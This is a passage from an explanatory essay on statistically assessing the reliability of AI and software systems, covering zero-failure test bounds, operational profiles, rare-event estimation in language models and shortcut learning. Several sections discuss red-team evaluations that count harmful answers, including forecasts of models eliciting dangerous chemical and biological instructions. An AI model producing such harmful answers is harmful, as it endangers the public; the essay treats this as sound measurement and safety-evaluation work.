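The second car faces a heavy tail of surprises. Each kind is extremely rare, but there are so many kinds that together they account for most of the risk. A billion miles of testing and about a thousand repairs improve the car by only 1 per cent. Koopman warned in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that, with such a tail, simply driving cars and fixing the failures that occur might not be enough to make them safe.

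The developers could use the Good–Turing estimate to tell which car they have. Each car meets about 1,000 surprises during the test. Hardly any kind of surprise occurs only once for the first car, but about 990 kinds do for the second, so roughly 99 per cent of the second car's future surprises will be of kinds that nobody has seen. A company can make the same calculation from its own list of failures if it has a consistent way to decide when two failures are of the same kind.

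Koopman's figures were hypothetical, and he put a question mark beside "heavy tail" on another slide. He has since given a reason to expect a heavy tail. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, he points out that ordinary things can combine in new ways. If a pedestrian is resting a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign, a car has to stop, wait for the pedestrian to cross, and then drive on, but if a construction worker is holding a stop sign on a loose pole, the car has to wait until the worker turns the sign round. People, poles and stop signs are all familiar, but the combination changes what the car should do. Billing questions combine in the same way, for instance when a customer moves house, changes tariff and disputes a charge in the same month.

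Koopman also argues that car companies have in effect conceded the point by employing remote staff to help when a car is unsure, but this doesn't establish how heavy the tail is. The fact that cars still make mistakes doesn't establish it either, because he defines an edge case as anything under-represented in the training data and says that any mistake without an equipment defect is one by definition. Failure records are better evidence. Those Adams studied at IBM included many faults that almost never caused a failure, so long tails of rare faults do occur, at least in conventional programs.

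A system with a heavy tail can still be acceptable. Both imaginary cars begin with the same failure rate, so if one surprise per million miles were acceptable, both cars would be. As Koopman says, the question is whether developers can catch enough of the edge cases for people to accept the remaining risk. The tail matters most when the required failure rate is far below the present one, because the developers of the second car can't reach the required rate by fixing the failures they see.

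### How accurate the profile has to be

Since every profile will be somewhat wrong, the assessor needs to know how much the error can matter. Let $P$ be the assumed profile and $Q$ the real one, and let $F(x)$ be the chance of failure on demand $x$. The resulting error in the failure probability is

$$p_Q - p_P = \sum_x \big(Q(x) - P(x)\big)\,F(x)$$

Because $F(x)$ lies between 0 and 1, this sum is largest if the system always fails on the demands that are more common than the assessor assumed, and never on the others. The sum then equals the total excess share of those demands, which statisticians call the total variation distance between the profiles. The same argument with $P$ and $Q$ exchanged covers errors in the other direction, so

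$$|p_Q - p_P| \le \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x |P(x) - Q(x)|$$

In the phone company's first table, questions about the due date make up 28 per cent of private customers' questions and 30 per cent of business customers'. Cancellations make up 2 per cent of private customers' questions and 20 per cent of business customers'. If the company used the private profile for its business customers, the excess would be 2 + 18, or 20 points. The failure probability is 2 per cent for private customers and 20 per cent for business customers, so the actual error would be 18 points, close to the maximum of 20.

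The error is usually much smaller than the bound. Suppose that 0.1 per cent of traffic is of a new kind on which the assistant fails 20 per cent of the time. The bound is 10 in 10,000, but the new traffic raises the failure rate by slightly less than 0.001 × 0.2, or 2 in 10,000, because it replaces old traffic that also failed occasionally. The phone company can ignore this increase under its limit of 2.5 per cent, but it would roughly triple the failure rate of a system that previously failed once in 10,000 demands.

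Counting conversations is rarely enough to make a profile accurate enough for estimating very low failure rates. If there are 50 equally common types of demand, and the assessor estimates their shares from 10,000 conversations, the total variation distance between the estimated and true shares will typically be about 2.8 percentage points. Reducing it to 0.1 points would take about 8 million conversations. Even then, the remaining error could shift the estimated failure rate by up to 1 in 1,000, or by more if the mix within each type was also wrong.

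An assessor who can sample from real inputs doesn't need to write the profile down. Most of the work is then judging the answers, and careful sampling can reduce it. *Adaptive Probabilistic Operational Testing for Large Language Models Evaluation* (Asgari, Guerriero and colleagues, 2025) tested ways of using extra information about each input to choose which ones people should label. On three sets of texts, these methods gave reliable estimates of how accurately DistilBERT, a small language model, classified sentiment. When only a few inputs could be labelled, there was a trade-off between estimating accuracy and finding failures. Classifying sentiment is a far narrower job than answering billing questions, so the results may not carry over.

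### Moving a bound to a new profile

It would be convenient if an assessor could convert a bound from one profile to another without testing again. In 2002 Bishop, in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, described a way to do this for conventional programs. He begins with a program whose developers remove each fault as soon as it causes a failure. If a fault causes failure with probability $\lambda$ on each test, the probability that it survives $T$ tests and then causes a failure on the next one is $\lambda(1-\lambda)^T$. Developers will almost certainly have found a fault with a large $\lambda$ by then, and one with a tiny $\lambda$ hardly ever matters. The worst case lies in between, at $\lambda = 1/(T+1)$, where the probability is just under $1/(eT)$, with $e \approx 2.718$. For a program that started with $N$ faults, the probability of failure on the next test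 is therefore below

$$\frac{N}{eT}$$

With 12 faults and 10,000 tests, the bound is 4.4 in 10,000. The assessor needs an estimate of how many faults there were, but doesn't need to know how often each one causes a failure. However, a heavy tail makes the bound useless. For Koopman's second car, with 100,000 kinds of surprise and a billion miles of testing, the bound is one surprise every 27,000 miles, although the car had only one every million miles before any repairs.

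This bound assumes an unchanged profile. To adjust it for a new one, Bishop measures how often each segment of the program runs per test. If segment $j$ has length $L_j$ in a program of total length $L$, and runs $q_j$ times per test under the old profile and $q'_j$ times under the new one, he multiplies the bound by

$$S = \sum_j \frac{L_j}{L}\cdot\frac{q'_j}{q_j}$$

For example, a program might have an opening segment that always runs, followed by two branches, with all three equally long. If testers send 99 per cent of tests down one branch and real use divides evenly, the ratios are 1, about 0.5 and 50, and $S$ is about 17. If testers divide their tests evenly and 99 per cent of real use goes down one branch, $S$ is 1. Testing the rarely used parts therefore protects the estimate against a change in use.

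Bishop tried the method on a reactor shutdown program with 12 known faults. $S$ ranged from 0.90 to 346, depending on the profiles used for testing and operation. It was highest when most test values came from the middle of the range and most operational values from the extremes. The failure rate stayed below the adjusted bound in the profile changes he plotted for this program and for a second one, which calculates antenna performance.

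The method requires access to the program's internals, and it assumes that each fault is in one segment and causes failures in proportion to how often that segment runs. Bishop admits that the second assumption can be challenged, because the inputs that trigger a fault can become more common even if the segment runs no more often.

This is the normal situation with a language model. A typical model puts every fragment of text through the same sequence of calculations, whether the customer asks about a due date or a cancellation. Every ratio, and therefore $S$, would be about 1 for any change of profile, even though the phone company's failure probability rises tenfold from private to business customers. Some models send different fragments through different internal parts, but there is no good reason to think each fault is confined to one part.

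The assessor could use types of demand instead of code segments, which requires no access to the model's internals. But then the answer again depends on how the assessor sorts the demands, and the ratio would require dividing by zero for any type the tests never covered.

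## Working out how much testing a claim needs

A test without failures is the easiest result to interpret. Suppose the phone company draws $n$ conversations at random from real use, and the assistant fails in none of them. If its failure probability were $p$, the chance of such a clean run would be $(1-p)^n$. At 95 per cent confidence, the company can rule out every $p$ for which that chance is below 5 per cent. The smallest $n$ that rules out a given $p$ is therefore

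$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

because $\ln 0.05$ is about −3 and, for small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is about $-p$. To support its limit of 2.5 per cent, the company needs 119 clean conversations. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the exact numbers as 299 for a rate of 1 in 100 and 29,956 for 1 in 10,000. A claim of 1 in a million takes about 3 million.

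*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains that 95 per cent confidence means that if the failure rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5 per cent. It doesn't mean there is a 95 per cent probability that the system is good enough, because that would also depend on how plausible this was before the test.

A rule that permits no failures needs the fewest tests, but it rejects many good systems. The table shows how many tests are needed to permit one or two failures when the claimed limit on the failure rate is 1 in 10,000. In each row, a system exactly at the limit has a 5 per cent chance of passing.

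| Failures permitted | Tests needed | Chance that a system ten times better than the limit passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 74% |
| 1 | 47,400 | 92% |
| 2 | 63,000 | 97% |

The company has to choose its row before it starts. If it plans to allow no failures but extends the test after one failure and again after a second, a system with a failure rate right at the limit passes about 9 per cent of the time instead of 5. If it repairs the assistant after a failure, it is testing a different system, so strictly speaking the count starts again.

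The amount of testing needed also depends on how far the true rate is below the limit. An assistant with a true rate of 1.8 per cent meets the company's limit of 2.5 per cent, but it would get through 119 conversations without a failure only about 12 per cent of the time. To have an 80 per cent chance of showing that this assistant's rate is below the limit, the company needs nearly 3,000 conversations.

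### Rates beyond the reach of testing

The requirements for aircraft are far stricter. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. On average it would run for 10 billion hours, or more than a million years, before it failed. With 10,000 copies running at once, testers would expect to wait 114 years for a single failure, and one failure is a very poor basis for an estimate.

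Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, then looked for ways around this. Testers could repair each fault as they find it and extrapolate from the improvement. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 98 per cent to 0.08 per cent over six versions. If that trend continued, the program would need about 17 repairs to reach one failure in a billion hours, even if it processed only one input a minute. But the last of those faults would cause a failure only once in 22 billion inputs. Testers working at a thousand times normal speed would need 42 years to find it.

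The engineers could also write three versions of the program and use the majority output. If each version failed once in a million runs, independently of the others, and the system ran once a second, the majority would be wrong about once in 100 million hours. If the failures weren't independent, the chance of the majority being wrong in a single hour could be anything up to about 1 per cent. The engineers can't find the actual rate by testing, because they would have to show that two versions almost never fail together, which takes about as many runs as testing the whole system.

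The same arithmetic applies to Russell's limit of one catastrophe in 10 million years. Without other evidence, an AI system would need 30 million years of use without a catastrophe to support that limit at 95 per cent confidence.

*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) also examined reliability growth, failure-free testing, redundancy and good engineering practice. Each could support a modest claim but was limited when the requirement was stricter. Combining them allowed stronger claims, but for some real systems these were still several orders of magnitude short of the required reliability.

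A short calculation shows how little a clean run promises about the future. Suppose the assessor begins with no idea of the failure probability and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After $n$ clean tests, the chance that the next $n$ are clean as well is

$$\frac{\int_0^1 (1-p)^{2n}\,dp}{\int_0^1 (1-p)^{n}\,dp} = \frac{n+1}{2n+1} \approx \frac{1}{2}$$

If a system gets through 30,000 test conversations without a failure, an assessor who knows nothing else about it should expect only about a 50% chance that it will get through another 30,000 without one. An assessor who already had good reasons to trust the system can expect better, so a claim about very rare failures depends heavily on those reasons.

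Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, looked back at their argument after about 20 years. They held that what an assessor can show depends on the system, the evidence available for it and what engineers know about similar systems. Other writers had often wrongly credited them with a fixed limit, such as 1 failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands, beyond which nobody can support a claim. They thought it absurd to apply one limit to all systems. Some people had also used the argument to defend certifying aircraft software without putting a number on its reliability, much as the AI companies in Russell's account object to any rule that they couldn't satisfy. Littlewood and Strigini instead wanted the analysis to show when the evidence gives only limited confidence that a system is safe, so that people could decide openly whether to accept the risk.

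They did think the number of tests had become less of an obstacle, because faster computers make it possible to simulate very long tests. Other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test set-up is trustworthy and whether the program that checks the outputs can detect a failure. For a language model, that program is the failure judge. Suppose the phone company runs 3 million clean tests but thinks there is a 1 in 20 chance that its judge can't detect some serious kind of failure. The company couldn't be much more than 95 per cent confident in the result, and running 30 million tests with the same judge wouldn't help.

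### What prior evidence can add

In principle, Bayesian inference is the way to combine tests with earlier evidence, but it needs a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. Few people could defend a complete prior, but more might be able to defend a single statement about the rate. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) gives the example of being 80 per cent confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. Conservative Bayesian inference starts from such a statement, considers every prior distribution that fits it, and gives the result for the most pessimistic one.

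With a clean test, that distribution is easy to find. Suppose the company wants to claim a failure probability below $b$, and before testing it is confident to degree $\theta$ that the rate is no higher than some stricter value $\varepsilon$. A pessimist puts all of the favourable belief at exactly $\varepsilon$, where clean tests support it least. The rest goes just above $b$, where a bad system is most likely to survive the tests. After $n$ clean tests, the company's confidence in its claim is then at least

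$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-b)^n}$$

If the claim is 1 in 10,000 and the stricter value is 1 in 100,000, reaching 95 per cent confidence takes this many clean tests:

| Prior confidence in 1 in 100,000 | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 57,100 |
| 50% | 32,700 |
| 80% | 17,300 |
| 90% | 8,300 |

A doubtful assessor needs more tests than the 30,000 given by the simple bound, and a confident one needs far fewer. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) similarly concludes that relatively high prior confidence could make the amount of testing needed for self-driving cars feasible. But the prior confidence has to be in something stricter than the claim itself. If the company is 80 per cent confident only that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, no number of clean tests will raise that confidence. This is because the pessimist assumes that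 a good system fails at the limit and a bad one just above it, and tests can't distinguish two rates that close.

If the system fails during the test, the pessimist could put all of the favourable belief at a failure rate of exactly zero, which that failure rules out. The assessor therefore also has to state the lowest plausible rate.

How much testing a claim needs depends a lot on where the prior confidence comes from. For conventional software, *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) mentions two sources, experience with similar earlier systems and confidence that the program contains no faults at all. In Littlewood and Strigini's view, good engineering practice is evidence that a program has no faults, but doesn't support any particular failure rate above zero. Such evidence may help with a small program that shuts down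 a reactor, but nobody believes that a general-purpose model will answer every question correctly. Its assessor therefore has to argue directly for a rate such as 1 in 100,000, and for a new model the record of older ones may be almost the only evidence.

### Counting tests that resemble one another

All of these numbers assume independent tests. Suppose the company collects 2,000 responses from 100 conversations of 20 turns each. If the assistant misreads a customer's tariff at the start, it will probably repeat the error, so the responses within a conversation carry less information than 20 separate ones. Statisticians measure this with the intra-cluster correlation $\rho$, which is 0 if the responses in a conversation are no more alike than any others and 1 if they all succeed or fail together. With $m$ responses per conversation, the effective sample size is

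$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

With a correlation of 0.2, this gives 2,000 / 4.8, or the equivalent of about 417 independent responses. The company needs more conversations, since making the existing ones longer would barely help: at this correlation, 100 conversations of any length can never give more information than 500 independent responses.

If none of the 2,000 responses failed, the simple formula would give a bound of 0.15 per cent, or 0.72 per cent with 417 in place of 2,000. Kaur warns that this substitution is only a rough guide and recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each conversation has its own failure rate. That model gives a bound of about 0.39 per cent here. Both corrections need a value for $\rho$, which can't be estimated from a test with no failures because there are none to cluster. The company has to take the correlation from other data or assume a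 high one. At a correlation of 1, the bound is 3 per cent, which is above the company's limit.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends conservative Bayesian inference to tests that may be correlated. It treats the chance of failing immediately after a failure as a separate unknown, and lets the assessor state how likely the tests are to depend on one another.

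Published results often omit the information needed for such a correction. Kaur's example is the report on Claude 2, a model Anthropic released in 2023. On 4 of 328 test prompts, the model gave a response that Anthropic judged more harmful than a standard refusal, which puts the share of such prompts between 0.33 and 3.09 per cent. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt and didn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so readers can't work out the rate per response, which is the rate users experience.

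### What a clean red-team test can show

Kaur applies the same arithmetic to red-team evaluations, many of which give a model a fixed list of harmful requests and count the harmful answers. The lists in the study have between 250 and 2,100 prompts. If a model gives harmful answers to 1 in 100 such prompts, a list of 520 will produce no harmful answers only 0.5 per cent of the time. If the rate is 1 in 10,000, the same list will produce none 95 per cent of the time, and the longest list will produce none 81 per cent of the time.

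Kaur measures the strength of the evidence by comparing two hypotheses, a given harm rate and half that rate. When the higher rate is 1 in 100, a run of 520 prompts with no harmful answers multiplies the odds in favour of the lower rate by about 14. When it is 1 in 10,000, the same run multiplies them by only 1.03, while a single harmful answer nearly doubles the odds in favour of the higher rate. A regulator who starts from even odds and considers an unsafe release a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay would need 915 prompts without a harmful answer to approve release in the first case, and about 92,000 in the second.

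Kaur concludes that present benchmarks are large enough for common harms but far too small for rare ones, and that below some failure rate no feasible benchmark could be large enough. The first conclusion holds if the prompts are nearly independent and representative. The second depends on what is feasible, and Kaur's ceiling of 100,000 prompts looks low for tests that a computer can score. In one experiment on small models, described below, researchers generated between 1.6 million and 4 million answers per model to each type of maths problem. Raising the ceiling proportionally lowers the smallest failure rate that a benchmark can test, but one in a billion would still be too low.

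### Testing where failures are likely

If an assessor knows where failures tend to occur, it is wasteful to spend most of the tests elsewhere. Importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution $Q$ that favours likely failures, and corrects for this by weighting each result:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x_i)\,\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}$$

Here $f(x_i)$ is 1 if test $i$ fails and 0 otherwise, and $P$ is the distribution in real use. Suppose the billing assistant fails once in 10,000 conversations, always in one kind of conversation that makes up 1 per cent of use. If the company takes half its tests from that kind, each failure counts as 0.01 / 0.5, or one fiftieth of a failure. The estimate is as precise as one from 50 times as many tests drawn from $P$.

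If a tenth of the failures occur in other conversations, the saving drops from a factor of 50 to less than 5, because each of those failures counts almost double in the estimate. Most of the uncertainty then comes from the few failures that the company didn't anticipate.

In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) tried importance sampling on school maths problems. They turned each problem into a template with blanks for the names and numbers, which gave about 100,000 versions. Failures were highly concentrated. For a small OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, 82 per cent of the failures on a problem about juggling balls came from versions that contained the fraction 2/7. To find such values automatically, the method starts with random versions, shifts its sampling towards those that fail, and repeats this ten times. It still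 draws some versions from the original distribution, so that no single failure can receive an enormous weight.

On one problem, an equally precise estimate for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite took 156 times fewer tests. Most of the other savings were less than tenfold, and in a few cases there was no saving. The 156-fold saving also depended on majority voting, in which the model answers each question 16 times and its most common answer counts, whereas a billing assistant normally answers once. With votes of 4 answers, the saving on the same problem almost disappeared, because more of the failures were then due to chance.

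The search also has to find some failures before it can learn from them, and Kim and colleagues left out combinations of model and problem with too few failures. "Five nines" means 99.999 per cent accuracy, or one failure in 100,000, but most of the failure rates they measured to within about 1 per cent were at least ten times higher.

### Rare answers to a single prompt

A language model can also fail because of an unlucky random choice in its answer. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, also presented at ICML, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) used methods from statistical physics to study such failures. Their model writes children's stories and has 8 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They gave it one fixed opening, about a rhinoceros in a forest, and counted a continuation as a failure if it was very hard to read according to a formula based on word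 and sentence length.

Their method samples from an altered distribution

$$p_\lambda(y) \propto e^{-\lambda\phi(y)}\,p(y)$$

where $p(y)$ is the model's own probability of writing continuation $y$, $\phi(y)$ is its readability score, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the sampling favours unusual scores. To draw from this distribution, the program cuts an existing story at a random point, lets the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result by a rule that favours the desired scores. Afterwards it combines the samples for several values of $\lambda$ and weights them back to the original distribution.

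According to the lay summary of *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, 8 million generations were enough to study stories with an estimated frequency of one in a hundred trillion. Many of the stories that were hardest to read mostly repeated one syllable. When the researchers doubled the length of the sampling runs, some of the rarest estimates changed by nearly 100%, so they claimed only that these were probably of the right order of magnitude.

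Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, object that nobody has checked those rarest estimates against independent values. When they tried the method on events whose probabilities they knew, it found none rarer than about 1 in 100,000. Their own approach changes the model's weights until the rare event becomes common, samples from the changed model, and corrects with importance weights. They tested it on more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion. On GPT-2, a small model from 2019, 128 samples per estimate were enough to bring 95 per cent of the estimates for the rarest events within a factor of about 16 of the truth, on average, though training the changed model takes extra computation. Each of these events was simply the appearance of a particular fragment of text in the output, which let the researchers calculate its true probability.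 An error such as "gives materially wrong billing advice" is much harder to turn into a signal that can guide the training.

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) leave the model unchanged and periodically shift sampling effort towards the unfinished answers that seem most likely to end in failure.

Any method that looks for failures can miss some of the ways a model fails. If Yang and colleagues' changed model almost never produces the kinds of failure that account for half of the true rate, the estimate will usually be about half of what it should be, and nothing in the samples will look wrong. The researchers admit that they can't use the weights they observe to certify that they have covered the paths they haven't seen.

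If failures aren't so rare, an assessor can ask the same question many times. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, put 90 safety prompts to four models, first 3 times each and then 100 times each. Every model failed at least once on more prompts in the longer test. This is expected because a prompt that fails 1 per cent of the time has a 3 per cent chance of failing at least once in 3 attempts and a 63 per cent chance in 100. Repetition gives a good estimate for each prompt, which is useful for the phone company's most common questions, but it gives little information about prompts outside the test. If the correlation between answers to the same prompt is 0.5, each model's 270 answers in the short test give about as much information as 135 independent ones, and its 9,000 answers in the long test about as much as 178.

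### Extrapolating to more queries

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use differences between prompts to forecast failures that haven't happened yet. They define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a randomly sampled answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A test with one answer per query records only success or failure, but elicitation probabilities show how likely each query was to cause a failure. Once millions of people use a model, much of the risk may come from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities.

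The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, convert each elicitation probability $p$ into a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$. By extreme-value theory, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three standard patterns under fairly general conditions. They assume the Gumbel pattern. If $S(\psi)$ is the share of queries that score above $\psi$, then for high scores

$$\ln S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

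They fit this straight line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. The point where $S$ equals $1/n$ is the forecast for the worst of $n$ queries. In the invented numbers below, the first two rows represent a test of 1,000 queries, and the line through them gives the other two.

| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the worst one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
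| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 |

In the main experiments, a language model wrote 100,000 requests for instructions on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these to forecast the worst among 10,000 to 90,000 others. For most tests, they calculated the probability of one particular harmful answer, which takes much less work than sampling and reading many answers.

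When the method used 900 queries to make forecasts for 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, 72 per cent were. The method's forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Low forecasts are the dangerous ones because they falsely reassure developers.

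The average error over all the settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If the 72 per cent describes the same forecasts, the other 28 per cent were wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000. An assessor can use such forecasts to decide what to investigate further, but can't treat any one of them as an upper bound.

The method also assumes that the ten highest scores already lie on the final straight line. If one query in 50,000 belongs to a kind that nearly always causes a failure, a test of 1,000 queries will probably contain none of them, and the forecast will miss those failures. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts only for up to about a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. They expect the line to continue to billions of queries, but that remains untested.

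### Why more tests can't correct the inputs

Each method needs someone to supply the distribution of inputs.

| Method | Inputs in the work described | What an assessor has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-failure bound, with or without a prior | Random draws from use | The draws match future use |
| Importance sampling (Kim and colleagues) | All versions of a maths problem, equally common | The true frequency of each input is known |
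| Sampling rare answers (Dorman and colleagues, Yang and colleagues) | One fixed prompt at a time | Other evidence shows how often each prompt occurs |
| Repeated sampling (Broadwater) | 90 benchmark prompts with equal weight | The prompts stand for those in use |
| Extrapolation (Jones and colleagues) | Queries from a single source | Later queries come from the same source |

Testing can't remove these assumptions. As with any wrong operational profile, the failure probability in use can exceed the one in the test by up to the total variation distance between the two distributions of inputs, and more tests, or cleverer ones, don't reduce that distance. If the phone company gets 30,000 clean results, but its tests omit a kind of conversation that makes up 1 per cent of use, it has shown only that the assistant fails less than once in 10,000 conversations of the kinds it tested. The failure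 rate in use could be slightly above 1 in 100, and 30 million clean tests from the same source would hardly change that.

Test requests can differ greatly from what users actually send. Kaur compared two widely used lists of harmful requests with 9,089 queries from real users. By two measures of textual similarity, the listed requests resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. The real queries were mostly ordinary use, and the lists may be closer to what attackers send, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

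## Checking whether test accuracy carries over to use

Developers usually test a machine-learning model by holding out a random part of their data, training the model on the rest, and measuring its accuracy on the held-out part. This catches a model that has merely memorised its training examples. But the held-out data come from the same source as the training data, so any accidental pattern in that source appears in both, and a model can pass the test by relying on it.

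### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a pattern that gives right answers on the test data but isn't the feature the task is about. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network did well on held-out pictures with the same arrangement, but no better than guessing when the researchers moved the shapes, because it had learned their positions. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the original pictures, since the moons were smaller. Nothing in the training data showed whether people had shape, size or position in mind.

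More data may not help. Cows usually stand on grass, so a larger collection of photographs mostly adds more cows on grass, and a network can still use the grass to recognise the cow. Geirhos and colleagues point out that such a network fails when the cow is on a beach.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, found a shortcut in medical imaging. They trained a neural network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), then tested it on X-rays from a network of hospitals in Indiana. They measured its AUC, the probability that a patient with pneumonia gets a higher score than a patient without it, which ranges from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect ranking. The AUC was 0.931 on held-out X-rays from the first two sources and 0.815 on those from Indiana.

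Pneumonia was present in 34.2 per cent of the Mount Sinai X-rays but only 1.2 per cent of the NIH ones. A program that ignored the lungs and gave every Mount Sinai patient the higher score would therefore reach an AUC of 0.861. The researchers trained another network only to recognise the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9 per cent of the X-rays from both sources. When they mapped which parts of the image it relied on, one strong clue was a metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right. But most parts of the image were enough on their own to identify the hospital, so covering the token wouldn't have removed the problem.

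This showed only that the network could have used the hospital as a clue, so the researchers built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each source, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two.

| Pneumonia rate in training, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on held-out X-rays from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

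As the hospital an X-ray came from became a stronger predictor of pneumonia, the network scored higher on the held-out test and lower on the Indiana X-rays. Only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia, so each Indiana score could be off by almost 0.1, but the same pattern appeared when NIH had the higher pneumonia rate.

The original score of 0.931 also overstated how well the network worked within each hospital. The network scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on NIH patients alone, no better than in Indiana. Much of its apparent skill came from comparing patients across the two hospitals, which doesn't help a doctor at either one.

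Using data from a single hospital doesn't reliably solve this. At Mount Sinai, a network could always tell whether an X-ray came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, the researchers expected data from one region to contain fewer misleading clues, but models trained on that data still did well on held-out data from the same source and badly on data from elsewhere.

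### Underspecification

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) found that networks trained on the same data often have different weaknesses, even if the data contain a misleading clue. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the same photographs with the same settings, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training. They then tested all 50 on ordinary held-out photographs and on degraded versions of those photographs.

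| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

If these results follow a bell curve, the best and worst of the 50 copies would differ by about half a percentage point on ordinary images and by about 11 points on pixelated ones. A copy's score on ordinary images did little to predict its score on degraded ones, because none of the correlations between the two was clearly different from zero.

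Underspecification means that many models fit the training and test data equally well but behave differently on other data. If a developer keeps the model with the best ordinary test score, its performance on pixelated images is left more or less to chance.

A shortcut is a wrong feature that a model has learned, whereas underspecification means the test can't distinguish between models, some of which may have learned the right feature. The two can occur together. The held-out test of stars and moons couldn't distinguish a network that used shape from one that used position, and D'Amour and colleagues found that changing only the random seed can lead models to learn different shortcuts.

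A shortcut can also exist without underspecification. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the picture didn't show, so a model that ignored the marks would have scored worse on the held-out test. Retraining with another seed would probably produce the same fault, so the developer has to change the data. When the problem is underspecification, the developer can train several copies and use a suitable stress test to pick one. An assessor also can't assume that a retrained model with the same test score will fail as often in use as the old one.

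### A deployed model checked from outside

Hospitals learned about this problem from a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, a supplier of hospital software, released it in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In 2021 Wong and colleagues published an independent check that found an AUC of 0.63, worse than earlier reports had suggested, according to *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*. The model caught 33 per cent of sepsis cases, and only 12 per cent of its alarms were right. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the AUC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83 across several independent checks.

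Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, suggest that one reason is the model's use of antibiotic orders as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so a model can score well by relying on those orders, but its warning then comes too late to be much use.

In 2022, Epic released a revised model that hospitals can adjust to their own past records. The company reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. Wong and colleagues then checked it on about 227,000 hospital visits in four health systems that had each made this adjustment. For a fair comparison, they set each system's alarm threshold so that the model caught 60 per cent of sepsis cases.

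| Health system | AUC | Threshold score needed | Share of alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

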